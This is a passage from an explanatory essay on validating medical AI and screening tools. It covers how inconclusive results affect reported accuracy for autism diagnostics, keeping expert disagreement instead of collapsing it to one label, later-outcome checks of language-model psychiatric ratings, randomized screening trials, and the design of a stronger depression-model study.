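EarliPoint agreed with the experts' diagnoses much less often when the experts were unsure. It may be less accurate for these children, whose signs of autism may be less clear, or the experts may have misdiagnosed more of them. If the device were equally accurate whether or not the experts were sure, and its errors were independent of theirs, about 31% of the uncertain diagnoses would have to be wrong to explain the whole drop. That seems high, so the device is probably less accurate for these children, but the data are not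 conclusive.

Leaving out the uncertain diagnoses removes many unreliable labels, but it also removes the hardest cases. The higher figures therefore do not apply to a clinic, which would use EarliPoint before knowing which children the experts would be unsure about. The figures for all 475 children are closer to what a clinic would see, although errors in the experts' diagnoses may make them too low.

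### When the tool gives no result

Canvas Dx gave no result for 290 of the 425 children (68%), including 58 of the 122 with autism. Among the 135 children who did get a result, its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 79%.

EarliPoint now has a "borderline" range as well. The company's 2026 submission to the FDA, reprinted in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026), adds a second study and covers 1,064 children aged 16 months to 7 years. The main analysis left out 252 children because the experts were uncertain and another 136 because their scores were borderline. The reported sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 81% therefore apply to only 64% of the children.

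The next table shows how much the results depend on the way researchers count children without a clear result. The EarliPoint figures cover the 812 children whose experts were certain.

| Children without a clear result | Canvas Dx: sensitivity / specificity | EarliPoint: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98% / 79% | 80% / 81% |
| Counted as negative | 52% / 95% | 69% / 85% |
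| Counted as positive | 99% / 18% | 83% / 66% |
| Counted as errors | 52% / 18% | 69% / 66% |

The last row gives lower limits for the sensitivity and specificity Canvas Dx would have without its "indeterminate" option, because the software would classify some of the indeterminate cases correctly if it had to give every child a positive or negative result. Megerian and colleagues, however, write that sensitivity and specificity would fall to these figures.

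Critics can fairly object that leaving these children out makes both tools look more accurate than they are, because a tool's measured accuracy can rise if it gives results only for easy cases. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* compares three ways of setting an uncertain range. In one example, the method that gave 47% of people a result was correct for 89% of them, and the method that gave 80% a result was correct for 85%.

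The makers defend withholding a doubtful result as safer than guessing. For this reason, Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026) analyze children without a result separately in *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*. The doctor can see a missing result, unlike an expert's uncertainty, and can refer the child to a specialist.

That defence holds if researchers also report how often the tool gives no result and what happens to those people. If doctors referred every child for whom Canvas Dx did not rule out autism, they would miss one of the 122 autistic children in the trial but refer 247 of the 303 others. If they treated the lack of a result as ruling out autism, they would miss 59 of the 122.

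The share of children who get no result also has to be measured where the tool will be used. In Resnik's specialist clinic, where 68% of the children had autism, Canvas Dx gave a result for 22 of 28. This share can also change over time, because the FDA (2025) has allowed the maker, under an agreed plan, to adjust the thresholds so that more children get a result.

A doctor can learn very little from a borderline EarliPoint score, since 14% of the autistic children and 19% of the others had one. The company argues that these children have a "distinct profile" because their likelihood of autism falls clearly between those of children who scored higher and lower, but the same would be true of the middle range of almost any useful score.

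### Preserving disagreement

Federico Cabitza and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should not reduce experts' ratings to one correct answer. Jafari and colleagues summarize this approach, called perspectivism, which treats disagreement as information worth keeping, and recommend training methods that use it.

The case against a majority vote is strongest when experts agree on the facts but apply different standards. Brown's interviewers, for example, often heard about the same fear but disagreed about whether it was disruptive enough to count as a phobia. A majority vote would hide that the diagnosis depends on how much disruption each interviewer requires.

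Preserving the ratings can lead to a better decision, even though a screening tool must still decide whether or not each person should be offered an assessment. Suppose a clinic considers one missed case as bad as nine false alarms. It should then assess anyone whose probability of depression is above 10%. If one in five clinicians would diagnose a patient, and that share is a fair estimate of the probability, the clinic should assess the patient even though a majority vote would be against a diagnosis.

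Developers can keep every rater's judgment when they train and test a model, and publish the rule they use to turn those ratings into a decision. This requires several raters for each case instead of one. Someone also has to decide how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Developers who use a majority vote make that choice too, but without anyone noticing.

### Later outcomes

Researchers can also check whether a tool's results predict what happens to people afterwards, most simply whether they are later diagnosed. Megerian and colleagues planned to follow children, including those who did not at first meet the criteria for autism. Follow-up can reveal cases that the first assessment missed, but the later diagnosis is still a clinician's judgment. A patient may also have recovered or become ill in the meantime, and doctors may diagnose someone only because the tool's flag led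 them to look harder.

Response to treatment depends less on clinicians' labels, but it is not specific to one diagnosis. Antidepressants are used for both depression and anxiety, so improvement does not show which of the two a patient had. Some people would also have recovered without treatment, and others do not respond even though the diagnosis is right.

Use of health services is easier to measure, because the records already exist. Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, had eleven models estimate the severity of PTSD from recorded interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.27 with spending on the participants' mental healthcare about a year later, so they explained about 7% of the variation in spending. The group with the highest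 scores accounted for about half of all the spending.

Participants had also filled in a PTSD questionnaire. After the researchers controlled for its score, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and later spending was only 0.09. It was statistically significant, but the interview added very little to a questionnaire that takes a few minutes.

Predicting spending is also different from diagnosing PTSD. Someone with severe PTSD who avoids doctors may cost nothing, while someone with another disorder may need expensive care. A model that measured only general distress might therefore predict spending well, so Kaliosis and colleagues checked the scores against diagnoses in health records. A randomly chosen person with a PTSD diagnosis had a higher GPT-5 score than one without it 75% of the time. The figure was 69% for depression and 64% for anxiety, so the scores were only somewhat specific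 to PTSD. The researchers advise care in treating cost as a sign of need.

The same study shows how much a result can depend on the standard. Two expert raters agreed almost perfectly on 187 of the transcripts (ICC 0.96), but their ratings correlated at only 0.44 with the participants' questionnaire scores, compared with 0.59 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was therefore better than the experts at predicting self-reports, but this does not prove that it was better at judging how ill the participants were.

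Several imperfect standards together can be more convincing than any one of them. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had six large language models rate five kinds of psychological problem from one-minute diary recordings that 108 people made over about two weeks. They compared the models' average ratings with the participants' own daily ratings, clinical interviews and dozens of other measures, such as personality traits and stress.

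The models' ratings of each problem were most closely related to people's own ratings of the same problem, with an average correlation of 0.42. For all but two of the five problems, antagonism and excessive self-control, the models' ratings were also related to the other measures in much the same way as the self-ratings were. This method can show whether a score measures roughly what it should, even if every standard contains errors. But it needs a lot of data on each person, and a clinic cannot use it to work out how many cases a tool would miss at a given cut-off.

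### Trials of screening

A randomized trial can test whether screening helps patients even if experts disagree about their diagnoses. Researchers randomly assign some people or clinics to use the tool and others to continue as usual, then compare the two groups' health some months later. If the tool finds people who benefit from treatment, the screened group should do better.

Such trials have to be large because most people who are screened are not ill. If 8% of people would be depressed after six months without screening and 7% with it, researchers would need about 11,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they randomized whole clinics. The trial of heart patients mentioned earlier was far smaller.

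A trial also tests everything that follows a positive screening result. If patients wait a year for therapy, even a perfect screening tool may do them no good. Researchers still need accuracy studies to tell whether a disappointing trial outcome is due to the tool or to the care.

### What a sound study would report

Two sets of reporting guidelines cover most of what readers need to judge a validation study. The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), published in 2011, apply to agreement between raters. Under GRRAS, researchers should state how they chose the raters and cases, how much training the raters had, what information the raters saw, whether they worked independently and why the sample was large enough. Researchers should also report confidence intervals with their results.

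STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends older guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies to artificial intelligence. Researchers who follow it should report why they chose the reference standard, whether they fixed the cut-off in advance, how much time passed between the test and the diagnosis, and how they handled missing or unclear results. They should also describe the model, the data used to develop and test it, and any differences in accuracy between groups of people.

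Following the guidelines exposes a study's weaknesses but does not remove them. The next table outlines a stronger study of a model that uses a recorded conversation to predict whether the person has major depression. It assumes that 10% of the participants are depressed and that none of the six clinics supplied data to develop the model.

| Part of the study | Participants | Raters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
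| SCID interview within a week | 1,500, from six clinics | One of 12 clinicians | Measure sensitivity and specificity |
| Second, separate SCID interview | 300, chosen at random | Another of the 12 | Measure the reliability of the diagnoses |
| Reading the transcript alone | 700, chosen at random | Three of 12 other clinicians | Compare the model with people doing the same task |
| LEAD diagnosis after six months | About 550 | A panel of three experts | Find errors in the SCID diagnoses |

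The first part would include about 150 people with depression. If the model's sensitivity were 85%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 6 points on either side for the whole group and about 14 points for a single clinic, with 25 cases. The study could therefore detect only large differences between clinics. The 700 transcripts match the earlier estimate of how many a replacement test needs at this prevalence.

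The LEAD panel would review everyone the model or the SCID interviewer judged depressed, about 350 people if the model's specificity were also 85%. It would also review a random 200 of the roughly 1,150 people both had cleared, because otherwise it would never find cases that both had missed. Each case found in this random sample would represent nearly six among the 1,150, so the estimate of missed cases would be rough.

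Before the study began, the researchers would fix the model version, instructions, cut-off and acceptable margin. Afterward, they would publish every individual rating and report the results three times, with unclear cases left out, then counted as positive, then counted as negative.

The study would require about 2,900 to 4,200 hours of clinicians' time if each SCID interview takes 45 to 90 minutes, each transcript takes 20 minutes to read, and each LEAD file takes 30 minutes per expert. A team without that much clinician time could leave out the LEAD panel, but some errors in the SCID diagnoses would then go unnoticed. It should keep the transcript readings, which take about 700 hours, because only they show how well clinicians do with the same information as the model.
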